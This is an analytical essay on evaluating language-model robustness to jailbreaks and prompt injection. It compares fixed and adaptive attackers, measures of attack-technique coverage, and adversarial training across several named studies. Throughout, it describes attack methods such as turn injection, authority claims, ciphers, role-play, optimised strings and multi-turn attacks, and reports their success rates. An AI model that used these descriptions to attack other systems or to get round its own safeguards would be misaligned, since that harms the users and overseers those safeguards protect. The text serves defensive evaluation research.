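A bug bounty pays outsiders to find flaws, so it can attract attackers whose methods the developer has not thought of. Anthropic's earlier system cards included results from live bounties in which people attacked the newest model directly. When the Opus 5 card came out, Anthropic was still setting up the bounty for that model.

Bounties can also test the classifiers and other safeguards around a model. In a risk report, Anthropic lists a bounty programme alongside real-time classifiers among its protections for more dangerous models. If nobody claims a reward, the safeguards may be strong, or too few skilled people may have tried to break them. A developer would have to report how many people took part, how long they spent and what access they had for readers to know which is true. Readers would need the same details to interpret the statement in the Opus 5.5 card that Anthropic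 had found no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity.

### When adapting adds little

Adaptive attackers don't always do much better than a fixed attack. Damianakis and Psounis tested Claude Haiku 5.5 on AgentDojo with four adaptive attackers. The best one broke 6 of 97 scenarios and the benchmark's fixed template broke 4, so testing with the template alone would have given a similar result.

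One explanation is that Haiku 5.5 resists this kind of attack well, whoever carries it out. Another is that all four attackers were too weak to find the jailbreaks a skilled person would find. The comparison included no human attackers. It is therefore more reassuring when fixed and adaptive attacks give similar results if the adaptive attacker has broken similarly well-defended models before.

### Could a campaign's score predict human success?

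None of these studies tests many models to see whether those with a low ASR against mutated prompts are also hard for people to break. In 2014, Just and colleagues collected 357 real faults, which let software researchers study the equivalent question. A similar study of jailbreaks would run the same mutation campaign on many models and then have people attack each one.

The results from human attackers would have to vary between models. In the contest run by Nasr and colleagues, people broke all 29 shared scenarios, so whether a scenario was broken could not correlate with anything. The time until the first success or the share of individual attackers who succeed within a fixed number of attempts would be more useful.

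With only a few models, a correlation could be due to chance. If the study found a correlation of 0.5 across 10 models, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.2 to 0.9. With 30 models, it would run from about 0.2 to 0.7. Models from one developer often share training methods, so 30 models from three companies would provide less evidence than 30 independently developed models.

Both tests would need the same harmful goals, the same judge and the same safeguards. The organisers would have to assign attackers to models at random, so that the most skilled did not all choose the same target, and keep the mutation campaign's results from the attackers. They would also have to allow for each model's age. Newer models may be better at resisting both mutated prompts and human attackers simply because developers have improved general safety training, much as larger test suites kill more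 mutants and find more faults.

Even a fairly high correlation could mislead a developer whose model refuses every mutated prompt. Across the 32 combinations that Nasr and colleagues tested, the ASRs of the fixed template and the search correlate at about 0.62. But in the 12 combinations where the template never succeeded, the search's ASR ranged from 47% to 89%. The study would therefore need to include many models with campaign scores near zero and report how much human attackers' success varies among them.

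## Does covering more attack techniques make the measurement more valid?

A model can score well in a campaign only because the tester left out the kind of attack that would have succeeded. One remedy is to test more kinds. Technique coverage is the share of techniques in a stated taxonomy that a tester tried or, in some studies, the share that succeeded at least once.

### The weakest class

Damianakis and Psounis give a formal argument for coverage. Suppose a taxonomy sorts attacks into classes, and each class has a survival rate: the share of scenarios in which the model withstands the best attacker who uses only that class. Then

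lowest survival rate among the tested classes ≥ lowest survival rate among all classes

because adding a class to a list can lower the list's minimum but never raise it. Here are four classes with invented results for 100 harmful goals:

| Class | Goals the attacker achieves | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | 2 | 98% |
| Role-play | 8 | 92% |
| Encoding | 15 | 85% |
| Long conversations | 60 | 40% |

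A tester who tries only the first three classes finds a lowest survival rate of 85%, but the lowest rate across all four is 40%. More testing within those three classes would not reveal the lower rate. A tester who skips only rewording does find the 40% rate. Both testers have covered 75% of the classes, so a reader can't tell from coverage alone whether a test included the class with the lowest survival rate.

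Even 40% may be too high, because a real attacker can switch classes. If no two of the four classes achieve the same goal, an attacker who tries all four achieves 85 goals, and the survival rate is 15%. The rate is 40% only if long conversations achieve every goal that the other classes do.

The average attack success rate (ASR) can also be misleading. It is 11.5% across role-play and encoding, and adding rewording lowers it to 8.3%. This looks like an improvement, although the model is the same and the attacker has gained an option. A broad test is therefore more informative if it gives a separate result for each class.

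Allowing an attacker to use a technique does not ensure that the technique is tested thoroughly. Damianakis and Psounis give an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). An older model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, withstood an adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios at 150 attempts. It withstood the attacker in only 36% of the same scenarios when the attacker had to use turn injection, which disguises planted text as another turn in the conversation. An attacker with a free choice could also have used turn injection, so the 60% figure overestimated worst-case robustness by at least 24 percentage points.

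### A sweep of 132 sub-techniques

Damianakis and Psounis built their attack tool, AutoPI, around PIAtlas, a taxonomy of prompt injections they published in *SoK: PIAtlas*. It classifies an injection by how the attacker constructs the planted instruction, not by what the attacker wants or where the text appears. Its six classes include obfuscation (such as encoding the text), social engineering (such as claiming authority) and scenario framing (such as presenting the request as fiction). The version in AutoPI divides the classes into 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques.

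For each scenario, AutoPI first tries a fixed seed injection. A language model then writes one short line for each of the 132 sub-techniques. If a line fails, the model writes up to three new versions, using a judge's diagnosis of what went wrong. AutoPI stops at its first success and makes at most 1 + 132 + 396 = 529 attempts. A second strategy uses every attempt to rewrite the seed, without the taxonomy.

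The researchers compared the two strategies on nearly 950 AgentDojo scenarios, with the open model Qwen3.6-35B as the target:

| Strategy, up to 529 attempts | Scenarios broken | Techniques that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting one strong seed | 67.0% | 20 of 34 |
| Sweeping the taxonomy | 42.9% | 31 of 34 |

All 20 techniques in the first row had appeared by the 100th attempt, and 99% of the successful attempts kept a technique from the seed. The sweep had covered 24 techniques by the 100th attempt, and more appeared after that.

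The narrow strategy gave the better measurement of how many scenarios an attacker could break. With up to 601 attempts, rewriting the seed broke 68.2% of the scenarios, and the two strategies together broke 70.6%. The sweep therefore added few broken scenarios, although it raised the number of successful techniques from 20 to 32. The extra techniques would matter more if the developer blocked those in the seed, since an attacker would then need others.

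The result also depends on having a strong seed. On IPI Arena, a benchmark with 41 scenarios, the same seed broke none. Rewriting it broke 12 and the sweep broke 14, so covering more techniques did not reduce the number of scenarios broken there.

A high success rate can come from very few ideas. The most successful attacker in the study was Climbing the Hill, a model its developers had trained in advance with reinforcement learning. It broke 84.1% of the AgentDojo scenarios using the same amount of compute as the sweep, and over 99% of its successful attacks contained a claim of authority. Its ASR is therefore weak evidence of how Qwen would handle an attacker who never claims authority.

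### Techniques that failed only in the sweep

AutoPI's coverage figures count only techniques that succeeded. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, the sweep succeeded with 9 of the 34 techniques, although it drew on the same list as before. A low figure can therefore mean a narrow attacker or a strong model, as can a low ASR. The argument about the weakest class applies to the classes a tester has tried, and it assumes the best possible attacker within each.

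The sweep fell short of that standard. It never succeeded against Qwen with fragmentation, rewording or emotional appeals, but each technique succeeded for at least one of the three other attack tools in the study. A tester who took the sweep's failures as evidence of resistance would have been wrong about all three techniques. Some of these failures may reflect the rule of stopping at the first success, which can end the search before it reaches later techniques.

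The number of attempts allowed for each technique matters too. Suppose a technique works 1% of the time in each of 900 similar scenarios. With four attempts per scenario, it would almost certainly succeed somewhere, so it would count as covered. But the tester would record a survival rate of about 96%, even though the technique could break almost every scenario with 529 attempts at each.

AutoPI also risks circularity because it uses PIAtlas both to write its attacks and to count them. To reduce this risk, Damianakis and Psounis had Claude Opus 5.5 label every tool's successful injections without knowing which tool had written them or which technique was intended. They also compared equal numbers of successes, since a tool with more successes has more chances to show a new technique. In the full results, AutoPI's sweep led the best rival by 31 techniques to 22. With 98 successes from each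 tool, the lead was 22.9 to 20.4.

Another check measured how much the wording of the injections differed, without using a taxonomy. The sweep's injections were the most varied on scenarios that the seed alone could not break. Over all scenarios, a rival, PIMiner, matched the sweep on one version of this measure and beat it on another. AutoPI probably produces a wider range of attacks, but the size of its lead depends on the sample and the measure.

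### What coverage can count

Coverage of risks is different from coverage of techniques. Rainbow Teaming, a jailbreak tool from 2024, used a grid with hand-defined risk categories along one side and attack styles along the other, and searched for a prompt for every cell. In a grid of 10 risks and 10 styles, a tool that used one successful style for every risk would fill only 10 of the 100 cells.

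Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak-Zero*, measure coverage of risks alone. They use 14 safety policies, each describing a category of harmful content, and eight languages, which makes 112 pairs. For each pair, a language model writes 10,000 prompts:

coverage = pairs with more than 1,000 unique successful prompts / all pairs

A prompt counts as unique if it shares few enough word pairs with every earlier success. This excludes near-copies but allows the same trick reworded. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that a tool can raise its coverage with a few highly effective strategies, so they measure diversity separately by counting the topics among the successes.

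The threshold can also hide many successful attacks. If exactly 1,000 unique prompts, or one in ten, succeeded in every category-language pair, coverage would still be zero. Hu and colleagues point out that high coverage can mean either an effective attacker or an unsafe model.

*Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming* likewise defines coverage by threat. Each of six problems, such as data theft or misuse of tools, counts as covered if at least one prompt exposed it. LEST, Moshood and colleagues' tool, counts the developers' documented safety claims instead. A campaign could reach full coverage by any of these measures using only one attack technique.

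He, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *ASPIRE*, count combinations. Each unique vulnerability consists of a harmful consequence, an injection method and an environment, meaning the place where the planted text sits, such as an email or a calendar entry. Their tool has one language model that looks for new vulnerabilities ("explore") and another that builds on promising ones ("exploit"). They tested each alone and then both together:

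| Search | ASR | Unique vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 45.5% | 24 |
| Explore only | 40.0% | 81 |
| Both | 52.4% | 96 |

The exploit-only search would look better to a tester who saw only the attack success rate, but it found fewer than a third as many vulnerabilities as the explore-only search. Part of this gap comes from the design, since the exploit-only search could use only ideas from an initial survey of the agent's tools. The vulnerability counts also don't show how many techniques worked, because one method that succeeds in ten environments adds ten vulnerabilities to the total.

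Counting unique vulnerabilities can also change how defences rank. Against ASPIRE's attacks on AgentDojo, PIGuard lowered the ASR from 52.4% to 42.0%, while MELON lowered it only to 51.0%. But in the same study, Damianakis and Psounis report that MELON removed 18 of the 96 unique vulnerabilities (18.8%) and PIGuard removed 12 (12.5%). That difference is small enough that another run might reverse it. Neither defence reduced the number of injection methods that worked.

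### From prompt injection to jailbreaks

The results from AutoPI, ASPIRE and Google all concern prompt injection. Jailbreaks come from the model's own user, so techniques that disguise the source of a text probably matter less for jailbreaks. Encodings, invented personas, fiction and instructions not to refuse are used for both jailbreaks and prompt injection.

The inequality applies to any set of attack classes, but the percentages do not generalize. Bugnot and colleagues' jailbreak results on GPT-4 are also consistent with the inequality, since a tester who left out only the fictional scenario would have covered 11 of the 12 operators but missed by far the strongest one.

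Jailbreak success can also vary widely within one technique. When Maple and colleagues tested a cipher attack on Mistral-7B, 15 of the 36 configurations never succeeded. When the cipher replaced every letter, the ASR was 17% with one teaching example in the prompt and zero with two or more. A tester who tried only a version with two examples could record ciphers as tested and conclude that they do not work.

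### Code coverage and neuron coverage

Code coverage is a much older measure of this kind, used in software testing. It is the share of a program's lines or branches that its tests run. A test can run a line without checking its result. If two tests call `larger(5, 2)` and `larger(2, 5)` but never check the answers, they run every line of the function and detect none of its mutants.

In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (2014), Inozemtseva and Holmes generated 31,000 test suites for five large Java programs and measured each suite's effectiveness by how many mutants it detected. Among suites with the same number of tests, the correlation between code coverage and effectiveness was low to moderate. Stricter kinds of code coverage did not predict effectiveness any better. Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that coverage helps developers find poorly tested code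 but is a bad target.

Chen, Gopinath and colleagues' objection to holding the number of tests fixed also applies to this study, so the study may understate the value of pursuing coverage. Even so, a suite's coverage adds limited information once its size is known. AutoPI's lead similarly shrank when the researchers compared equal numbers of successes.

*DeepXplore* (Pei and colleagues, 2017) introduced a similar measure for neural networks called neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that at least one test input activates above a set threshold. Researchers hoped that inputs activating more neurons would reveal more of the network's behaviour, as tests that run more code can reveal more faults.

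In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada and colleagues modified existing attack programs to also increase neuron coverage. The resulting inputs revealed fewer defects and looked less natural, which suggests that activating a neuron was a poor sign that a test had examined anything important.

Techniques are closer to what an attacker does than lines of code or neurons are, so these results do not show that technique coverage must fail too. Technique coverage is also harder to inflate with trivial changes. Damianakis and Psounis note that changing capitals or adding irrelevant opening words raises some measures of textual variety but does not count as a new technique. However, code coverage and neuron coverage also seemed sensible until researchers compared them with fault detection. Neither Damianakis and Psounis nor He and colleagues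 tested whether campaigns with higher technique coverage better predict which models will withstand a new attacker.

### Is a taxonomy only a longer list of operators?

AutoPI turns each of the 132 entries in the list into an instruction for a language model to write that kind of injection, so each entry is effectively a mutation operator. If the list comes from past attacks, covering all of it tests only techniques people already knew. Estimates of unseen techniques don't remove this limit, because they apply only to techniques the generator can produce.

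PIAtlas gives a partial answer by basing its classes on a simplified account of how a model handles text: the model reads the text, attributes it to a source, recognises and ranks any instructions, weighs the reasons to comply, judges the situation and chooses a form of reply. If every injection has to interfere with at least one of these six decisions, then even attacks nobody has thought of yet will belong to one of the six classes.

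But the *SoK* paper describes the classes as heuristic and based on current understanding, and predicts that researchers will revise them. Also, having a class that covers a future attack doesn't test a model against that attack. "Obfuscation" would include a cipher invented next year, but a model's refusal of this year's ciphers may not predict its response to the new one.

A tester can include a technique without testing the real attack. One technique in AutoPI's sweep uses meaningless strings of characters that make a model comply. Attackers usually find these strings by mathematical search, but AutoPI runs no such search, so its language model writes text that only looks like them. A model that ignores this imitation may still be vulnerable to a real string.

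Real injections also combine techniques. The typical hand-written template that Damianakis and Psounis examined used three, whereas AutoPI's sweep targets one sub-technique at a time. The 34 techniques form 561 pairs and 5,984 sets of three, so a sweep that targets each technique separately leaves most combinations untried.

The coverage percentage depends on the list of techniques. Thirty-one techniques out of 34 is 91%. If researchers added ten techniques to the list and none had succeeded yet, coverage would fall to 70%, though neither the model nor the attacks had changed. Coverage percentages from two campaigns are therefore comparable only if both use the same version of the same taxonomy.

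Still, a taxonomy compiled independently of a tool can reveal gaps that the tool's own results do not show. Damianakis and Psounis found that the benchmarks commonly used to evaluate agent defences contain only two to four of the six classes. Developers can use such gaps to choose which attacks to try next, much as programmers use code coverage to find lines that no test has run.

Researchers could also test this objection by freezing a taxonomy, measuring many models' survival rates for each technique, and waiting for people to discover new attacks. They would then check whether each new attack fits an existing technique and, if so, whether the models that resisted that technique also resist the attack. A quicker test would hold out one of the six classes at a time and check whether results on the other five predict which models withstand it. If they don't, results on all six may also be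 a poor predictor of which models would withstand a seventh.

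## Does training on mutated prompts protect against other attacks?

Developers also train models on generated attacks. In adversarial training, they give a model many attacks, along with either the responses it should produce or a reward for resisting them. This training can directly test whether a set of mutation operators represents attacks other than the ones it generates. If training on the mutated prompts also protects the model against held-out attacks, which were not used in training or tuning, the model probably learned something general from those prompts.

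### Leaving one family out

The usual test sorts attacks into families, trains the model on all but one, and attacks it with the family left out. The tester repeats this for each family and compares three attack success rates (ASRs) on it:

share of protection that carries over = (b − o) / (b − w)

Here b is the attack success rate before training, w is the rate after training that includes the family, and o is the rate after training that omits it. If b is 40%, w is 4% and o is 31%, a quarter of the protection carries over. If o is 13% instead, three-quarters carries over.

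A tester also needs to train a copy of the model on the unmutated seed prompts. If that copy resists the omitted family just as well, the protection came from the harmful requests in the seeds, not from the mutation operators.

Information can leak between families and make protection look broader than it is. Two tools may use the same role-play under different names, so a model trained on one has already seen the other. If the same harmful requests appear in training and testing, the model may have learned to refuse those topics in any wording. Developers may also try 20 versions of the training and keep the one that does best on the omitted family, which makes that family part of the tuning.

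### Training on too few kinds of attack

Damianakis and Psounis cite a finding from HarmBench, a set of standard jailbreak tests from 2024, that adversarial training protects least against attacks unlike the one in the training data.

Training on more attacks doesn't help if they are all alike. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* that existing training against prompt injection relies on a handful of hand-written templates and fails outside them. Attacks from a generator rewarded only for success can be just as narrow. Damianakis and Psounis report that their generated attacks clustered on two templates, and that adding them to the training data raised the attack success rate on an unseen family from 25.7% to 30.7%. A rise that small could be due to chance, but it gives no sign that the training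 protected against the unseen family.

He et al. propose RETA, a method that rewards the attack generator for using strategies that its earlier attacks did not. Each of six adaptive attacks then succeeded less than 10% of the time, averaging 2.92% on one of the two models tested and 3.75% on the other. If each attack was run on 40 scenarios, as in the study's tests of older defences, those averages correspond to 7 and 9 successes in 240 attempts. RETA also trains the model to reason about whether each action serves the user's task, so the result doesn't show how much the variety of attacks contributed.

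A jailbreak study cited by Damianakis and Psounis provides better evidence that variety helps. With the same number of training examples, models resisted unseen attacks better when the examples covered more of the skills that attackers use.

Training against one kind of attack can make a model more vulnerable to another. Damianakis and Psounis report that when Anthropic trained early versions of a model to recognise instructions planted in tool output, those versions became more likely to obey instructions planted in text the user had pasted.

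### Lessons from Gemini

Google DeepMind used three attack programs to train Gemini 2.5 to resist prompt injection. TAP and Actor Critic write attacks in ordinary language, while Beam Search builds strings of random-looking text. The developers collected thousands of successful attacks and paired each with a response that ignored the planted instructions and did what the user had asked (Shi, Lin et al., 2025, *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*).

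They kept some tools out of the training data. The model saw attacks hidden in emails, for example, but none in calendar events. The researchers then ran all three programs against the new model and recorded how often the best attack from each stole a passport number:

| Attack program | Email (in training), Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar (held out), Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
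|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The average attack success rate fell by 47 percentage points on both the email and calendar tools. TAP's success rate fell by 46 points on email but by only 5 on the calendar, where it still succeeded almost every time. Because an attacker can choose the best program, the average overstates how well the protection carried over to the calendar.

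The comparison does not isolate the effect of the training, because Gemini 2.5 was also more capable. Shi and colleagues think its greater capability made it more vulnerable to attacks written in ordinary language, so adversarial training may have helped more than the table suggests.

Before these tests, Shi and colleagues had replayed 1,799 prompts containing attacks developed against Gemini 2.0. The prompts involved five tools, none of which appeared in the adversarial training. The attack success rate fell from 92% on Gemini 2.0 to 18% on Gemini 2.5. The researchers write that they would have overestimated the new model's robustness without the adaptive tests.

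Even for the adaptive tests, the researchers withheld only the tools from training. The same three programs generated the training and test attacks, so the results do not show how well Gemini 2.5 would withstand attacks from a fourth. The researchers call any protection against unknown attacks "unquantifiable" and recommend adding other safeguards around the model. In the calendar test, a warning placed after the untrusted text reduced TAP's success rate on Gemini 2.5 from 94.6% to 6.2%.

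### Training on plain requests

Training that includes no jailbreaks can still protect a model against many kinds of them. *ATTENTIONSWITCH* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that leaves a model's existing weights unchanged and strengthens or weakens the output of about a fifth of the model's attention heads, the components that combine information from different parts of a text. The defence learns which heads to adjust, and by how much, from a small set of examples.

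The researchers tested AttentionSwitch on five open models with 2,115 harmful prompts, divided equally among nine kinds of attack. Without a defence, the models rejected about 71% of these prompts on average. One version of AttentionSwitch learned from 15 harmless prompts and 15 harmful ones. The harmful ones were five plain requests, five hand-written jailbreaks and five prompts from GCG, which searches mathematically for a string that makes the model comply. This version rejected 96.58% of the test prompts. Another version, which learned from 15 harmless prompts and 15 plain harmful requests, rejected 96.44%.

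With plain requests excluded from the test, the second version rejected 96.1% of the remaining prompts, all from kinds of attack missing from its training examples. Protection clearly carried over to new attacks, but most of it did not require training on jailbreaks, since training on plain requests alone did almost as well as training on all three families. Training only on hand-written jailbreaks did slightly better than either, rejecting 98.32% of the prompts, so jailbreak examples can still help.

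One explanation is that most jailbreaks still contain the harmful request in some form, and the training made the models better at detecting it. This may help less against prompt injection, where the planted instruction may be harmless in itself, such as a request to forward a document. In that case, the model has to identify who wrote the instruction.

A model could also reject every attack by refusing every request, so Obidov and colleagues tested the models on 500 ordinary requests. The version trained on plain requests gave helpful answers to 98.5% of these ordinary requests. Models conventionally fine-tuned on 30 examples rejected 96.1% of attacks but answered only 24.6% of the ordinary requests.

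The nine kinds of attack are less independent than they look. Six of them, including GCG, use computer-optimised strings, and one of those six is a variant of GCG. The training and test prompts also came from the same public benchmarks. The researchers chose the defence's settings using a few hand-written jailbreaks and GCG prompts, so neither family was fully held out, even for the version trained only on plain requests. They did not use PAIR, another of the nine, in training or tuning.

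The study also includes adaptive versions of GCG and PAIR, which developed their attacks against the defended models. These are average results for the version trained on plain requests, counting every harmful prompt that a model did not reject as a success:

| Attack | No defence | Defence, fixed prompts | Defence, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 9.6% | 0.7% | not tested |
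| Hand-written jailbreaks | 42.8% | 5.6% | not tested |
| GCG | 30.5% | 4.4% | 11.1% |
| Five other kinds of optimised string | 25.0% | 3.0% | not tested |
| PAIR | 51.1% | 6.2% | 18.5% |

The fixed PAIR prompts succeeded only a third as often as the adaptive version, so they made the defence look much stronger than it was. Even so, training on 30 examples cut the adaptive attack's success rate from 51.1% to 18.5%. This is good evidence that protection can extend to an unfamiliar adaptive attack, at least on open models of modest size, although a stronger attacker could do better than PAIR.

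### GPT-Red and its defenders

OpenAI trained its attacker, GPT-Red, by self-play, in which attacking and defending models train against each other. In each round, the attacker receives a goal and a place to plant text, such as a search result or a file. It can try drafts on the defender before submitting a final attack. The attacker earns a reward if the attack is valid and succeeds, and the defender earns one for resisting it and completing the user's task. As the defenders learn to resist one attack, the attacker has to find another, so the training data change as the defenders improve.

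In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often ended up using only a narrow class of strategies. OpenAI then trained it against many defenders, especially ones that resisted different kinds of attack, so that no single trick would work on all of them. In one test, OpenAI trained an attacker against nine fixed defenders and tried the attacks it had found for each defender on the other eight. The attacks did not always transfer, which suggests that the attacker had learned to exploit weaknesses specific to each model. OpenAI judged the variety of GPT-Red's attacks by reading them, so it is unclear what share of known techniques they cover.

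OpenAI's researchers compared GPT-Red with people on scenarios from a public prompt injection competition in late 2025. They removed the human-written attack from each scenario and had a model write a new one against GPT-5.1. GPT-5.5, an ordinary model, did about as well as the human attackers without testing its attacks on the defender first, and better when it could test them. GPT-Red, which could also test its attacks, succeeded in far more scenarios than either the people or GPT-5.5. OpenAI cautions that this doesn't make GPT-Red better than people in general, because people may find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red misses. A model trained only on GPT-Red's attacks would not have been trained against those.

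OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. It ranked a set of the attacks by success rate, trained the model on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. It also kept one dataset in each area of use, such as web search, and all the coding tasks out of training. In these tests, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks. In other tests, it resisted 95.9% of attacks that imitate a model's own reasoning, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1, which had not trained on attacks from GPT-Red or its predecessors.

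These tests used new or harder examples, but GPT-Red or related attackers had generated the attacks. None of the competition's human-written attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6, but the researchers replayed them unchanged, so their writers had no chance to adapt. In Anthropic's tests, another fixed set of human-written injections often succeeded against GPT-5.6 Luna. A perfect result on one set may therefore not carry over to another set or another version of the model.

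OpenAI also ran GPT-Red itself against GPT-5.6 in the competition's scenarios, and the attack success rate was below 4%. GPT-Red could adapt its attacks to GPT-5.6, but GPT-5.6 had been trained on GPT-Red's attacks. A model that had learned to resist only the kinds of attacks GPT-Red tends to produce could have an equally low rate.

### Which tests were both new and adaptive?

A strong test of broad protection needs an attack method missing from the model's training and an attacker who can adapt to the trained model. Many held-out tests meet only one of these conditions:

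| Test | New to the model | Could the attacker adapt? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5, replayed prompts | tools | no | 18% succeeded |
| Gemini 2.5, calendar | tool | yes | 0% to 94.6% succeeded |
| GPT-5.6, held-out datasets and coding | tasks | no | model resisted over 50%, up to 89% |
| GPT-5.6, competition attacks | human-written attacks | no | none succeeded |
| GPT-5.6, attacked by GPT-Red | scenarios | yes | under 4% succeeded |
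| AttentionSwitch, fixed PAIR prompts | attack method | no | 6.2% succeeded |
| AttentionSwitch, adaptive PAIR | attack method | yes | 18.5% succeeded |
| RETA, six attacks | attack programs | yes | under 10% succeeded for each |

The percentages come from different models, goals and attackers, so they can't be used to rank the defences. The two tests that meet both conditions, adaptive PAIR and RETA's, found substantial protection, but both used fairly small open models and automated attackers. None of the tests in the table had people attack a newly trained model and adapt to its replies.

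A defence can resist new but fixed attacks and still fail against attacks that adapt to it. Damianakis and Psounis note that SecAlign's developers trained it on two simple kinds of attack and found that it also resisted stronger kinds that were not in its training. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive search later defeated its successor, Meta SecAlign, almost every time.

### A test that has become training data

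Training on a tool's prompts also changes what a low score from that tool means. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that a model resists a wide range of attacks. A broadly robust model would have a 90% chance of a low ASR against the tool, and a model with large gaps would have a 30% chance. A low ASR then raises the probability of broad robustness to

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 75%.

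Now suppose the developer has trained the model on the tool's prompts, giving either kind of model a 95% chance of a low ASR. A low ASR now leaves the probability at 50%, because both kinds are equally likely to produce it. The score still measures how well the model resists those prompts, but it is no longer evidence about other attacks.

This can happen even if the developer trains on other prompts from the same operators and never on the test prompts themselves, because a new mutated prompt may differ from the training prompts only in its wording. Testing on a fresh random sample from the generator therefore doesn't solve the problem.

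Successive models can also appear to improve for this reason. OpenAI had been training its models on attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors since GPT-5.2, and GPT-Red's success rate fell with each new OpenAI model in a series that began with GPT-5.3. The trend shows that the models were getting better at resisting this family of attackers, but not how much of the improvement would remain against an unrelated one.

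An outside tester may not know whether a developer has trained a model on prompts from a public tool such as GPTFuzzer. The tester can check by writing new operators and comparing them with the tool's operators on two models. Suppose both sets succeed 30% of the time on an older model that never trained on the tool's prompts. If the tool's operators succeed 1% of the time on the newer model and the new operators succeed 12% of the time, the 1% probably reflects training on the tool's operators. The 12% is better evidence of how the model handles unfamiliar attacks, but only until the developer trains on the new operators too.

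A high ASR remains informative after training because it means attackers can still jailbreak the model with operators the developer knows about and has trained it on.
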